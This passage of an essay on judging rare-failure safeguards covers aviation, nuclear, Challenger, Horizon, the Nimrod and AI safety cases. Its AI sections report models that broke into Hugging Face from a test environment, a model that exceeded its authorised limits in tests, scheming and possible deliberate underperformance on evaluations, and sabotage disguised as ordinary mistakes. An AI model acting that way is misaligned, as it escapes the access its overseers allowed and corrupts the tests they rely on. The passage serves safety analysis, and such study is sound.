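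The false reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing had left these alarms out of its simulator tests, in which it moved the stabiliser directly. The fault that required the pilots to respond therefore also made them less likely to respond correctly. The plant's operator may have the same problem. If whatever disables the automatic valve also sets off thirty alarms, and the operator then fails one time in three, both safeguards will fail together once in 3,000 demands rather than once in 100,000.

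The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the FAA's response times. The three-second figure dated from decades earlier, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which fault is coming, while airline pilots on an ordinary flight expect none. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer response times, even for events they expected. But manufacturers had to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second. AIN (2019), an aviation news outlet, quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that the assumptions about crews, "even though consistent with current industry guidelines, turned out to be incorrect".

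The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop ways to validate such assumptions, and that manufacturers consider every alarm that might accompany a fault. A good test would give ordinary airline pilots the whole set of alarms in a simulator, without warning them first. Even if thirty out of thirty responded in time, the rule of three would support only a claim that pilots fail no more than about one time in ten. A design that needs pilots to fail much less often than that should have another safeguard, as Boeing's revised software does. According to Shepardson (2019), the software compares both sensors, does nothing if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and normally acts only once.

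The assessment had to be right about the pilots whom airlines actually employ, even though some people blamed the pilots in the crashes and better-trained crews might have coped. The crashes don't show that designers should never count on people. The Joint Authorities Technical Review credits human abilities for aviation's excellent safety record, and people can sometimes deal with a fault that no designer thought of.

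### Demands on a rule

Pilots and operators are only the last of the people who can prevent an accident. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) cites an analysis that found 387 root causes behind 180 significant events at nuclear plants. People were responsible for at least 92% of these causes, but operators for only about 8%. Most came from maintenance or from decisions by managers and organisations. Reason calls such mistakes "latent failures" because, like the hidden faults in a blowout preventer, they can go years without causing harm.

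Rules are supposed to prevent many of these mistakes. Suppose two managers at the plant must sign a permit before anyone starts a dangerous job. They have considered 2,000 permits in ten years, and no accident has followed. That record is less impressive than it looks beside the valve's, because most of those jobs were safe enough to approve and the plant lost nothing by refusing some of the others.

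An institution faces a *demand* when following its rule would go against the interests of the people who must apply it. These managers face one when they should refuse a job but would lose something by refusing, such as a week's production. Perhaps only three of the 2,000 permits were like this. If the managers refused all three, the (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) rule gives a four in five chance that they will refuse the next one. The 95% limit is much worse, because managers who gave in 63% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all three. If there were no such permits, ten quiet years are almost no evidence of what the managers would do.

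The three refusals may also be poor evidence about the next demand, because a manager who has turned down a job worth $10,000 may not turn down one worth $50 million. Testing a valve with the gas off has a similar problem, but engineers can repeat that test with the gas on. It is much harder to stage a realistic test of whether a manager would refuse a $50 million job.

The people who want the permit can also find ways around the approval process. They may split the job into smaller ones that need no signature, wait until the stricter manager is on holiday, or persuade the owner to rewrite the rule. Past exceptions can make the next one easier. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, called the gradual acceptance of warning signs the "normalization of deviance".

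A lack of demands can be a good sign, though, because people may not bother to propose a reckless job if they know the managers will refuse it. A record with no refusals could therefore mean that the rule works very well or that it has never mattered. To find out which, an investigator would have to ask what jobs people had considered proposing and why they didn't.

James Reason explains why managers tend to favour production over safety when the two conflict. Spending on production has fairly predictable results and its successes are seen quickly, while spending on safety has uncertain results and success means only that nothing happens. Managers may also blame a bad safety record on careless operators and point to the safety devices they have installed. A long period without accidents can make it harder to defend the next refusal to put production ahead of safety, even if earlier refusals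 are the reason there were no accidents.

### Nuclear weapons and the meaning of a near miss

Researchers have long disagreed about whether good organisation can make a dangerous technology extremely safe. A group at Berkeley studied organisations with excellent records in demanding work, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and looked for what they had in common. Their work became known as *high reliability* theory. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists several features these theorists recommend: independent backups, constant training, learning from near misses, and letting the people closest to a danger act without waiting for permission.

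The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that small failures, each harmless alone, sometimes combine in ways nobody could foresee. This is most likely in systems that are *complex*, with many parts that affect each other, and *tightly coupled*, so that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) describes Perrow's main example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves that controlled cooling water. Backup valves were closed, and a tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck, but its indicator light showed that it had moved. Each fault alone would have been unremarkable, but a reactor has so many parts that even a billion-to-one combination may eventually occur.

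In *The limits of safety*, the political scientist Sagan used formerly classified records to challenge the belief that nuclear weapons could remain a safe deterrent. Scholars, officials and the public based this belief on the fact that, by the early 1990s, the United States had handled thousands of the weapons for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion or an accidental war.

One of the near misses he describes happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at an air defence centre in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and signalled to the pilots to stop.

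In another case, the safeguard itself was the source of the danger. The Air Force kept a bomber near its missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if the base fell silent, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. In January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have cut off commanders' contact with both the base and the bomber, as a Soviet attack might have.

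In a conference paper also titled *Limits of safety*, Sagan gives three reasons why organisations that manage nuclear weapons can't be as safe as people hope. These organisations are so complex that adding backups often creates hidden ways for everything to fail together, as at Thule. They are tightly coupled, so one failure quickly leads to others. And their members have their own interests, which limit what the organisations learn from accidents and near misses.

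High reliability theorists can read the same stories as successes. The bombs at Thule had safety devices designed to prevent a nuclear explosion in a crash, and no nuclear explosion occurred. The officer in Wisconsin was close to the danger and acted at once, as the theory recommends. If an organisation has several layers of protection, some will fail now and then, and a near miss shows that another layer worked.

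Fifty years without an accidental war can't settle how likely one was. Suppose there were ten serious near misses in that time. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in all ten would be about 60% if each had a one in 20 chance of causing it, and 99% if each had a one in 1,000 chance. The good outcome is therefore less than twice as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one, which makes it weak evidence for the lower. Counting only the years, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6% a year, which is still a high risk.

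A more useful question is what kept each near miss from becoming something worse, and whether it would work again. A safety device in a bomb is present in every bomb of that design, and engineers can test it. An officer who gets to the runway in time is a much weaker reason for confidence, even if he did exactly what he should have. By this test, the Thule crash counts partly in favour of the bombs' designers and against the people who planned the flights.

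Sagan's research also creates a difficulty for the view that organizations can be highly reliable, because he found near-accidents that were previously unknown. High reliability depends on learning from such events, and people outside the units involved can't learn from events they never hear about. Some people inside those units may have learned a good deal, though, and some of the secrecy was unavoidable.

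Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the high reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. The choice of examples seems to matter, because the crew of an aircraft carrier lands aircraft every day and soon sees the results of a mistake, while an organisation that has to prevent an accidental nuclear war gets almost no real practice at it. The Berkeley group may be right about how carriers became reliable, but an organisation that copies the carriers' methods can't assume it is equally reliable.

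### Promises by AI companies

AI companies have written rules about when they will delay a model or stop developing it. When a model is valuable but the company's own evidence suggests that it isn't safe enough, following these rules means acting against the company's commercial interest, often while competitors continue developing their own models.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge in a new version of its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

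This is strong evidence that the company could change the rule that was supposed to bind it. Anyone who treated the earlier pledge as a permanent safeguard was wrong. The new exception also matters because it weakens the promise when competitors are close behind. The company then has the most reason to break it, because a pause would put it at the greatest disadvantage.

Anthropic changed the policy openly, which gave outsiders a chance to stop relying on the old one. The change isn't evidence that the company broke its rule or kept developing a model it should have stopped. A serious argument for the exception is that a pause may do little for safety if one careful company pauses and less careful ones don't. But that argument is about whether the pledge was wise, and it doesn't make the pledge any more reliable as a safeguard.

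In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Shelving the release seems to have been a real sacrifice, because a new model would presumably have brought in money. The decision is evidence that OpenAI's tests could find a serious problem and that somebody with enough authority acted on the result.

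It is only one success, however, and the (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) rule gives a two in three chance of another. Conditions also made it easier to withhold the model. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, so another incident would have been especially embarrassing, and the company still had other models to sell. Withholding a model would be harder if a competitor had just taken the company's customers and it had nothing else to offer. Outsiders also can't tell how often the company has released a model despite similar concerns from tests. And managers might have shelved this model without a written rule, so the decision doesn't show that one made the difference.

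Anthropic changed a promise about future development, while OpenAI made a decision about one model, so the two events can't simply be compared as a failure and a success. A company can make a good decision under a weak rule or ignore a strong one.

### What outsiders can check beforehand

An institutional safeguard rarely has to act, so people who rely on it need evidence they can get without waiting for that to happen. They can look at how much power the safeguard's rule gives the people it is supposed to restrain.

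| | The plant's two-manager rule | Certification of the 737 MAX | An AI company's own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the rule? | the owner | the US authorities, not Boeing | the company |
| Who sees the evidence? | the managers and the staff who propose the job | Boeing, and the FAA in part | the company, and outsiders it chooses to show |
| Who can stop the activity? | either manager, unless the owner overrules them | the FAA, which had delegated many approvals to Boeing employees | the company's leaders |
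| What does refusal cost them? | lost production and perhaps a bonus | for those employees, possible conflict with their employer | revenue, and ground lost to competitors |

In principle, certification was the strongest of these arrangements, because Boeing could not rewrite the rules or sell the aircraft without the FAA's approval. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through separate groups. Boeing had not updated some important documents after making the software more powerful. The panel believed that if FAA engineers had known the details, they would probably have asked for further analysis, which would probably have revealed the danger.

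The FAA had also given up some of its power to refuse approval. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it first kept the right to approve the safety analysis that covered the stabiliser, then handed this to Boeing's authorised staff in December 2016, about three months before it certified the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review heard of undue pressure on such staff. It thought the FAA had too few experienced specialists to supervise delegation, though it did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use. Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA of the changes to MCAS many times. Even if it had, an assessor should ask what the regulator understood, as well as what the company sent.

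An institution can improve on each of these points. An AI company could agree not to weaken a rule without a year's notice or the consent of an outside body. It could give evaluators the original test results instead of a summary, and let them publish their findings without its permission. The plant's owner could promise not to overrule or dismiss a manager for refusing a permit, and a union or regulator could check whether the owner keeps it.

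An inspector could test some of this by submitting a permit that the managers ought to refuse, without telling them that it is a drill. If they sign it, he has found a fault before it hurts anyone. If they refuse, he has learned less, because refusing in a drill seldom costs as much as refusing a real permit. He should also look for past refusals that were expensive and find out what happened to the people who made them.

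Some research supports such checks. Reason cites a study that compared safe and unsafe companies which were otherwise alike. Top managers' concern for safety best distinguished the two groups, followed by an effective system for reporting safety information. But managers can easily claim to be concerned, so an assessor should look for what they have given up for safety.

Organizations can make refusal easier before they need it. If a plant keeps a week's product in storage, a manager can refuse a job without letting down a customer. An AI company can finish its tests before announcing a release date or signing contracts that depend on the new model.

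## The burden of proof and the written safety case

An inspector who looks into the plant's permits may find no proof either that the managers would refuse a dangerous job or that they would approve it. The outcome then depends on which side has the *burden of proof*, because that side loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question.

Suppose a new valve has failed once in 100 tests, and people disagree about whether it fails on fewer than one demand in 100. The owner can't show that it does, because the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about one in 21. A critic can't show that it doesn't, because a valve with a failure rate of exactly one in 100 has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 tests. With the same test results, the plant runs if the critic has to prove the valve too unreliable, but stays shut if the owner has to prove it reliable enough.

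If the valve had failed 30 times in 100 tests, or passed 10,000 without a failure, both rules would give the same answer. The burden of proof matters when evidence is thin, as it nearly always is for rare failures. If one side's mistake would do more harm than the other's, that is a reason to put the burden on that side.

### The eve of the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA managers held a conference call with Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Each booster was a stack of segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and the forecast for *Challenger*'s launch the next morning was below freezing. On the coldest earlier launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and a lot of hot gas had leaked past them. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least that warm.

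NASA's booster managers objected that the data were inconclusive, because gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F. One said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's team left the call for about half an hour to confer. Its senior managers overruled the engineers, and the company then recommended launching. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

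Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. He said this reversed the usual position, in which a contractor had to show that its hardware was ready to fly.

The commission later compared all the earlier launches and found that O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a one in 300 chance that the seven damaged flights included the four coldest. Nobody saw this comparison during the conference, because the engineers' charts left out the flights with no damage.

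Even this comparison wouldn't have met the demand Boisjoly described. All seven flights with damaged O-rings had returned safely, so nobody could have proved that the next one wouldn't. Under the usual rule, NASA would have needed evidence that the seals worked near freezing. It had none, despite its managers' estimates of the shuttle's reliability, because no shuttle had launched in such cold.

Vaughan, the sociologist who wrote of the "normalization of deviance", argued that the managers worked in a culture that expected engineers to support a recommendation with numbers, and the engineers had few. She did not think the managers had knowingly broken the rules. If she is right, the burden of proof can shift without anyone deciding to shift it. The chairman of such a meeting could guard against this by stating at the start what will happen if neither side can prove its case.

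### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. The subpostmasters who ran most branches had to cover any shortfalls in their accounts. Over the next sixteen years, courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases involving Horizon evidence. The Post Office brought about 700 of these prosecutions.

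Prosecutors in England have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but a rule about computer evidence shifted part of that burden in practice. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought this impractical, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then presumed that a computer had been working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it hadn't.

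A subpostmaster therefore needed evidence of a fault in Horizon, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that might contain it. Seema Misra's lawyers asked repeatedly for such records before her trial in 2010. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

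A computer's accounts can be right nearly all the time and still be poor evidence of theft. Suppose that in a year Horizon creates a large false shortfall in ten branches out of 10,000, and that subpostmasters steal large sums from another ten. Then 99.9% of branches have no false shortfall, but half of the large shortfalls are false. Prosecutors select cases from the branches with large shortfalls, where a presumption based on how computers usually perform is weakest.

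The presumption wasn't the only cause of these convictions. Prosecutors must disclose material that could help the defence, and the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to do so. Full disclosure might have let defendants overcome the presumption. Section 69 might not have prevented the convictions, since a Fujitsu employee could have testified that the system was working.

A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including Ladkin and Littlewood, proposed in 2021 that a party relying on a computer should first disclose the computer's known errors and how its owner manages them. If those records raise a real doubt, that party would have to prove the computer's output reliable. This seems better than either older rule, because it requires evidence from the party that holds it and doesn't require anyone to prove in court that every cash register is reliable. In January 2025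 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption, and it closed the consultation in April.

Any such reform depends on someone having kept the records. Bloomfield and Rushby use Horizon to illustrate why engineers may need to treat a system's logging as critical, even though the system could run from day to day without it.

### Putting the burden on the operator

A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The operator has to make this argument and bears the burden of proof, so a regulator who finds it unconvincing can refuse permission without proving that the system is dangerous.

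Britain adopted safety cases partly because rules that specified exactly what companies had to do had worked badly. A British committee found in the 1970s that such rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect, according to *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016). The British nuclear industry had formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Offshore oil and the railways followed later.

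Engineers usually build a safety case from claims, evidence and arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a *claim* as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. *Evidence* is something that establishes a fact, such as a test log. An *argument* is the rule that links evidence or smaller claims to the claim they support.

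For the plant's valve, the top claim might be that over the next five years the shutdown system will fail on no more than one demand in 50. The system fails if gas is still flowing ten seconds after the pressure passes 100 bar. Three sub-claims support the top claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Failures per 100 demands |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor and controller send "close" promptly when the pressure passes 100 bar, and keep sending it | a proof about the program, and 1,000 trials of the real sensor with no failures | at most 0.3 |
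| The valve is not jammed when the signal arrives | records of similar valves, which jam once in ten years, and monthly tests | about 0.4 |
| A valve that isn't jammed shuts in time at full flow | 1,000 tests with no failures | at most 0.3 |

The argument linking them is that if the gas doesn't stop in time, at least one of these three things has gone wrong. The total failure rate is therefore no more than about one in 100 demands, below the limit of one in 50. The case also assumes that the gas is dry, that the temperature stays between −10 and 40 degrees, and that staff change the seals every year. An assessor who is 95% confident in each of the three figures can add the three 5% doubts and be at least 85% confident in the total.

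### Three defeaters

A *defeater* is a reason that, if true, would undermine a claim or the step that supports it. An assessor visits the plant and finds three.

**The technicians turned the gas off for every test.** The 1,000 tests therefore don't support the claim about full flow. The owner answers this by running 300 new tests with the gas on, all without a failure, which supports a limit of one failure in 100. He also has to run the monthly tests with the gas on, or faults that appear only at full flow will stay hidden. The total rises to about 1.7 failures per 100 demands, just under the limit of two, so the top claim still holds.

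**The sensor's reading returns to zero above 102.3 bar.** The controller could therefore send "open" during a fast surge, and the proof about its program did not cover this danger. The 1,000 trials missed it too, because the technicians raised the pressure slowly and stopped at 102 bar. The owner replaces the sensor with one that stays at its maximum reading, then repeats the trials with fast surges to much higher pressures. If every trial succeeds, this defeater is gone, because the design no longer has the fault.

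**The plant's gas is sometimes wet.** The owner replies that the case assumes dry gas. That makes the argument valid, but it doesn't protect anyone on a wet day. Records show that the gas is wet 2% of the time, and nobody has tested the valve in those conditions. If it always failed with wet gas, the total would be

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.017 ≈ 0.037,

or one failure in 27 demands. This defeater stands, and the case doesn't support the top claim for this plant. The owner could test the valve with wet gas, stop production whenever a meter detects moisture, or claim only one failure in 25. Stopping production relies on the meter, which would then need evidence of its own.

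The assessor found these three by walking round the plant and asking how people had run the tests. The argument would have looked complete to someone who read only the original table, because every box was filled in.

### The Nimrod

A Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably reached a pipe carrying very hot air in a bay beside a fuel tank. The danger came from design changes made over decades, including the addition of air-to-air refuelling.

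The Nimrod had a safety case, which BAE Systems prepared for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave thought it had been the best chance to find the danger before the accident, and called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". At the end of its work, BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but gave the ministry the impression that it had finished the job. Neither the ministry's team nor QinetiQ checked the work properly, and QinetiQ signed it off anyway.

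Haddon-Cave traced much of this to an assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for thirty years. People who believed that had little reason to look hard for hazards and came to treat the safety case as paperwork. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety", meaning a document that confirms a decision without influencing it.

A burden of proof protects people only if someone is willing to say that a safety case doesn't meet it. The burden was rightly on the people responsible for the aircraft to show that it was safe, but nobody with the power to reject their case examined it closely.

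### Confirmation bias and the search for doubts

Nancy Leveson has argued that requiring engineers to make the case that a system is safe encourages *confirmation bias*. They will tend to look for evidence that it is safe and explain away evidence that it isn't. She thinks safety engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as hazard analysis traditionally does.

John Rushby's answer is that the argument should be *indefeasible*, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. He and Robin Bloomfield have built this into a method called Assurance 2.0, in which engineers examine a case from several sides. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) lists a positive view, a negative view, and a view of the remaining risk and confidence. For the valve, the positive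 view is the table of sub-claims, the negative view is the list of defeaters, and the remaining risk is the wet gas.

Assurance 2.0 also counters confirmation bias by having the assessor ask how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. By this standard, the valve's 1,000 tests with the gas off do not support the claim about full flow, because a valve that sticks only at full flow would be just as likely to pass them. An engineer who looked only for evidence consistent with the claim would have counted all 1,000 in its favour.

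This answers much of Leveson's objection, because a team that follows the method has to write down reasons why its system might be unsafe. But the same team still decides which doubts are credible, and the people who prepared the Nimrod's case would presumably have dismissed many. Readers can also mistake "indefeasible" for "certain". A team can show that it has answered the doubts it found, but it can't show that there are no others. Indefeasibility is therefore an aim, and a company that says it has reached it should expect the same questions as anyone else who claims certainty.

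### Numbers for confidence in an argument

An official who has to accept or reject a long safety case might want a single figure for how far to trust it. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques for calculating one. For each, they tried to reproduce the proposers' example and then change it so that the technique gave an absurd result. They succeeded for nine. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example didn't suit the exercise.

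In one case, they extended an example to a system with 21 hazards and good evidence about each. The technique rated the support for "safe" at 0.80 out of 1. When they replaced the evidence about one hazard with almost worthless evidence, the rating fell only to 0.77. They then relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, and the rating fell to 0.08.

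Another technique included an assessor's confidence that the engineers had identified every hazard. When Graydon and Holloway lowered that confidence from 99.9% to 0.1%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90% to 86%. Under a third technique, a list of hazards could score very highly even if one incompetent engineer wrote it and another checked it. The score would be high because the two worked independently and there were records of their competence, even though those records showed that they were incompetent.

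Strong evidence about one hazard shouldn't make up for weak evidence about another, since either could destroy the system. The valve's case avoids this problem by adding up the failures and the doubts. But adding is very pessimistic in a long case. If there are 100 sub-claims with 99% confidence in each, the doubts add up to 100%, which leaves no guaranteed confidence in the whole case.

The positive evidence for the techniques was slight. Graydon and Holloway found one experiment with 31 master's students and one survey, in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a technique would make assessments more accurate. They put the burden of proof on a technique's proponents, who should show that its results are trustworthy before anyone uses it to approve a critical system.

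That seems right, and it applies to verbal judgements too. An assessor who calls a case "compelling" may be no more accurate than one who calculates 90%. Graydon and Holloway worry more about the number because people may trust it more than they should. They did not show that the underlying probability theories are wrong. An assessor can still use rough figures to find which part of a case matters most, as in the example of the valve and the wet gas.

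### Safety cases for AI models

Researchers began to propose safety cases for the most capable AI models in about 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) described four kinds of argument a developer might make: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The same year, Anthropic sketched safety cases for an imaginary model whose developers could no longer rule out that it was able to cause a catastrophe.

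Google DeepMind published a detailed example in 2025. Phuong and colleagues argued in two steps that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers don't intend.

1. To cause severe harm this way, a model would need both *situational awareness*, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, and the ability to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans could.
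2. Tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on this case for three months. They report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) that the tests moderately confirmed the narrow claims, such as that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed. The tests only weakly confirmed the stronger claim the case needed, that the model lacked the ability in real use. Among other gaps, the case contained no proof that the model hadn't deliberately done badly on the tests.

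The reviewers also disputed the first step, in which DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm. They cited two cases where severe harm happened without anyone at the company needing to hide anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

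CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, because the reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion or about 100 or more deaths, and Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. Both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind's claim was about deliberate sabotage, which colleagues might notice more easily. But a saboteur could choose a change that looks like an ordinary mistake, so the examples put the burden back on DeepMind to show that its oversight would catch such a change.

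This review covered only one case, and one of the reviewers had helped invent the method they used. They praised DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests and for listing possible defeaters itself. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the case in its deployment decision or had written it only as research. It is fair to conclude that the published case didn't establish its top claim, but not that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

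AI safety cases may also go out of date quickly. According to the same review, situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful, so developers are working to improve abilities that the argument relies on the model lacking. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what behaviour would make it invalid. Lee and colleagues point out that companies often build products on another firm's model and don't control that firm's updates to it. After an update, the product's safety case may describe a model that customers no longer use.

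Feakins and colleagues make the broader criticism that developers have mostly presented their safety cases after building a model, on the basis that it doesn't behave badly in tests. An aircraft engine is safe because its designers made careful decisions from the start, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence for that. In their view, the safety case for a model should likewise begin before training.

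### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI moved in that direction after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In August it kept on hold its largest planned run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company as wanting "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", where alignment means how far a model acts as its developers intend. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August.

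A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the guidelines, such as tamper-proof records of what a model did and a monitor that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of finished models.

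By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had written that he didn't know whether the September proposal would be enough, but that it would be far ahead of existing practice if OpenAI fully implemented it.

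The proposal puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue training, where Boisjoly thought it belonged. But OpenAI both writes the case and decides whether it is good enough. Its safety group may review the decision, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee it. Outsiders would have more reason to rely on these cases if someone without a stake in the model could reject one.

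The speed of AI development makes this harder. The DeepMind review took about four person-months, but less than four weeks passed between OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra and its decision to shelve the next version. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues add that AI systems can now write documents that look coherent even if nobody at the company understands the risks. They propose testing whether the decision-maker can explain the safety case, challenge it, and predict what would happen if something changed.

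### Safety cases or risk reports

Some critics would rather have developers publish *risk reports*, which estimate how dangerous a model is and set out the evidence on both sides. A developer writing one doesn't have to conclude that the model is safe. Anthropic has published such reports, and METR has reviewed them. Feakins and colleagues describe a related criticism from within AI safety, that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

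If a company will release its model only after someone writes a successful safety case, its staff are under pressure to write one. An analyst who is free to conclude that a model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster can be more candid. Haddon-Cave had a similar concern about the Nimrod and suggested calling safety cases "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. They also think that a good safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout a system's life, so the criticism applies to bad safety cases.

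A risk report doesn't determine what the company does next. A company can honestly report a 2% risk and release the model without anyone having to show that 2% is acceptable. A safety case is supposed to include that step. A company can combine the two by committing to a risk limit in advance, publishing a candid estimate, and holding the model back unless an independent reviewer agrees that the evidence puts the risk below the limit.

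### Whether demanding proof would forbid everything

Nobody can prove that anything is certain to be safe, so a rule that required such proof would stop every plant, aircraft and medicine. This objection has much less force against requiring the valve's owner to show no more than one failure in 50 demands. He can meet that requirement with a few hundred tests and a new sensor, provided that he deals with the wet gas. Thiokol's engineers likewise wanted NASA to wait for a warmer day, not to stop flying.

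Refusing permission can also do harm. If the plant's current valve fails once in ten demands, an inspector makes the workers less safe by rejecting a new one because the owner can show only a failure rate of one in 27. The owner should have to show that the new arrangement is better than the one it replaces. Someone who wants to delay a medicine should likewise have to consider the patients who would go without it.

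Operators can often meet the burden in stages. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a system whose whole fleet must run for a billion hours over its lifetime without a serious failure. Only a few copies will be in use in the first year, so its maker might need confidence in only 100,000 hours of operation for that year. If earlier analysis has given strong grounds to believe that the design has no faults, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing could be enough, which ten copies could complete in six weeks. The first year's experience would then support a claim about the second, when more copies are in service.

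Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this may not work for AI systems, because nobody understands these systems well enough to supply the strong grounds at the start. A developer can still begin with limited access and few users, but a small trial reduces the harm from a failure only if the failure stays inside the trial. For example, the models that broke into Hugging Face were in a test environment when they did it.

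Sometimes nobody can produce enough evidence and a failure would be irreversible. A rule that puts the burden of proof on the operator forbids the activity in those cases, and it should. But the operator may be able to change the activity instead of giving it up. The plant's owner could run at a pressure that the vessel can withstand with the valve stuck open, and collect his evidence about wet gas at that pressure.

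## Calibrating a claim and putting it into words

Someone has to decide how confidently to state the claim that a safety case supports. One way to check such judgements is to collect many of them and see how often they were right. A person is well *calibrated* if about 90% of the statements she makes with 90% confidence prove true, and the same holds at other levels of confidence. A single statement can't show whether she is. If an engineer is 90% sure that a valve will pass its next test and it fails, this may be the one time in ten when a well-calibrated person would be wrong.

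### How often people are right when they feel certain

In 1977 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published a series of experiments on extreme confidence, which Plous describes in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. In the first experiment, people answered hundreds of general knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and gave the probability that each answer was right, from 50% to 100%. When they said 100%, they were right only 70 to 85% of the time.

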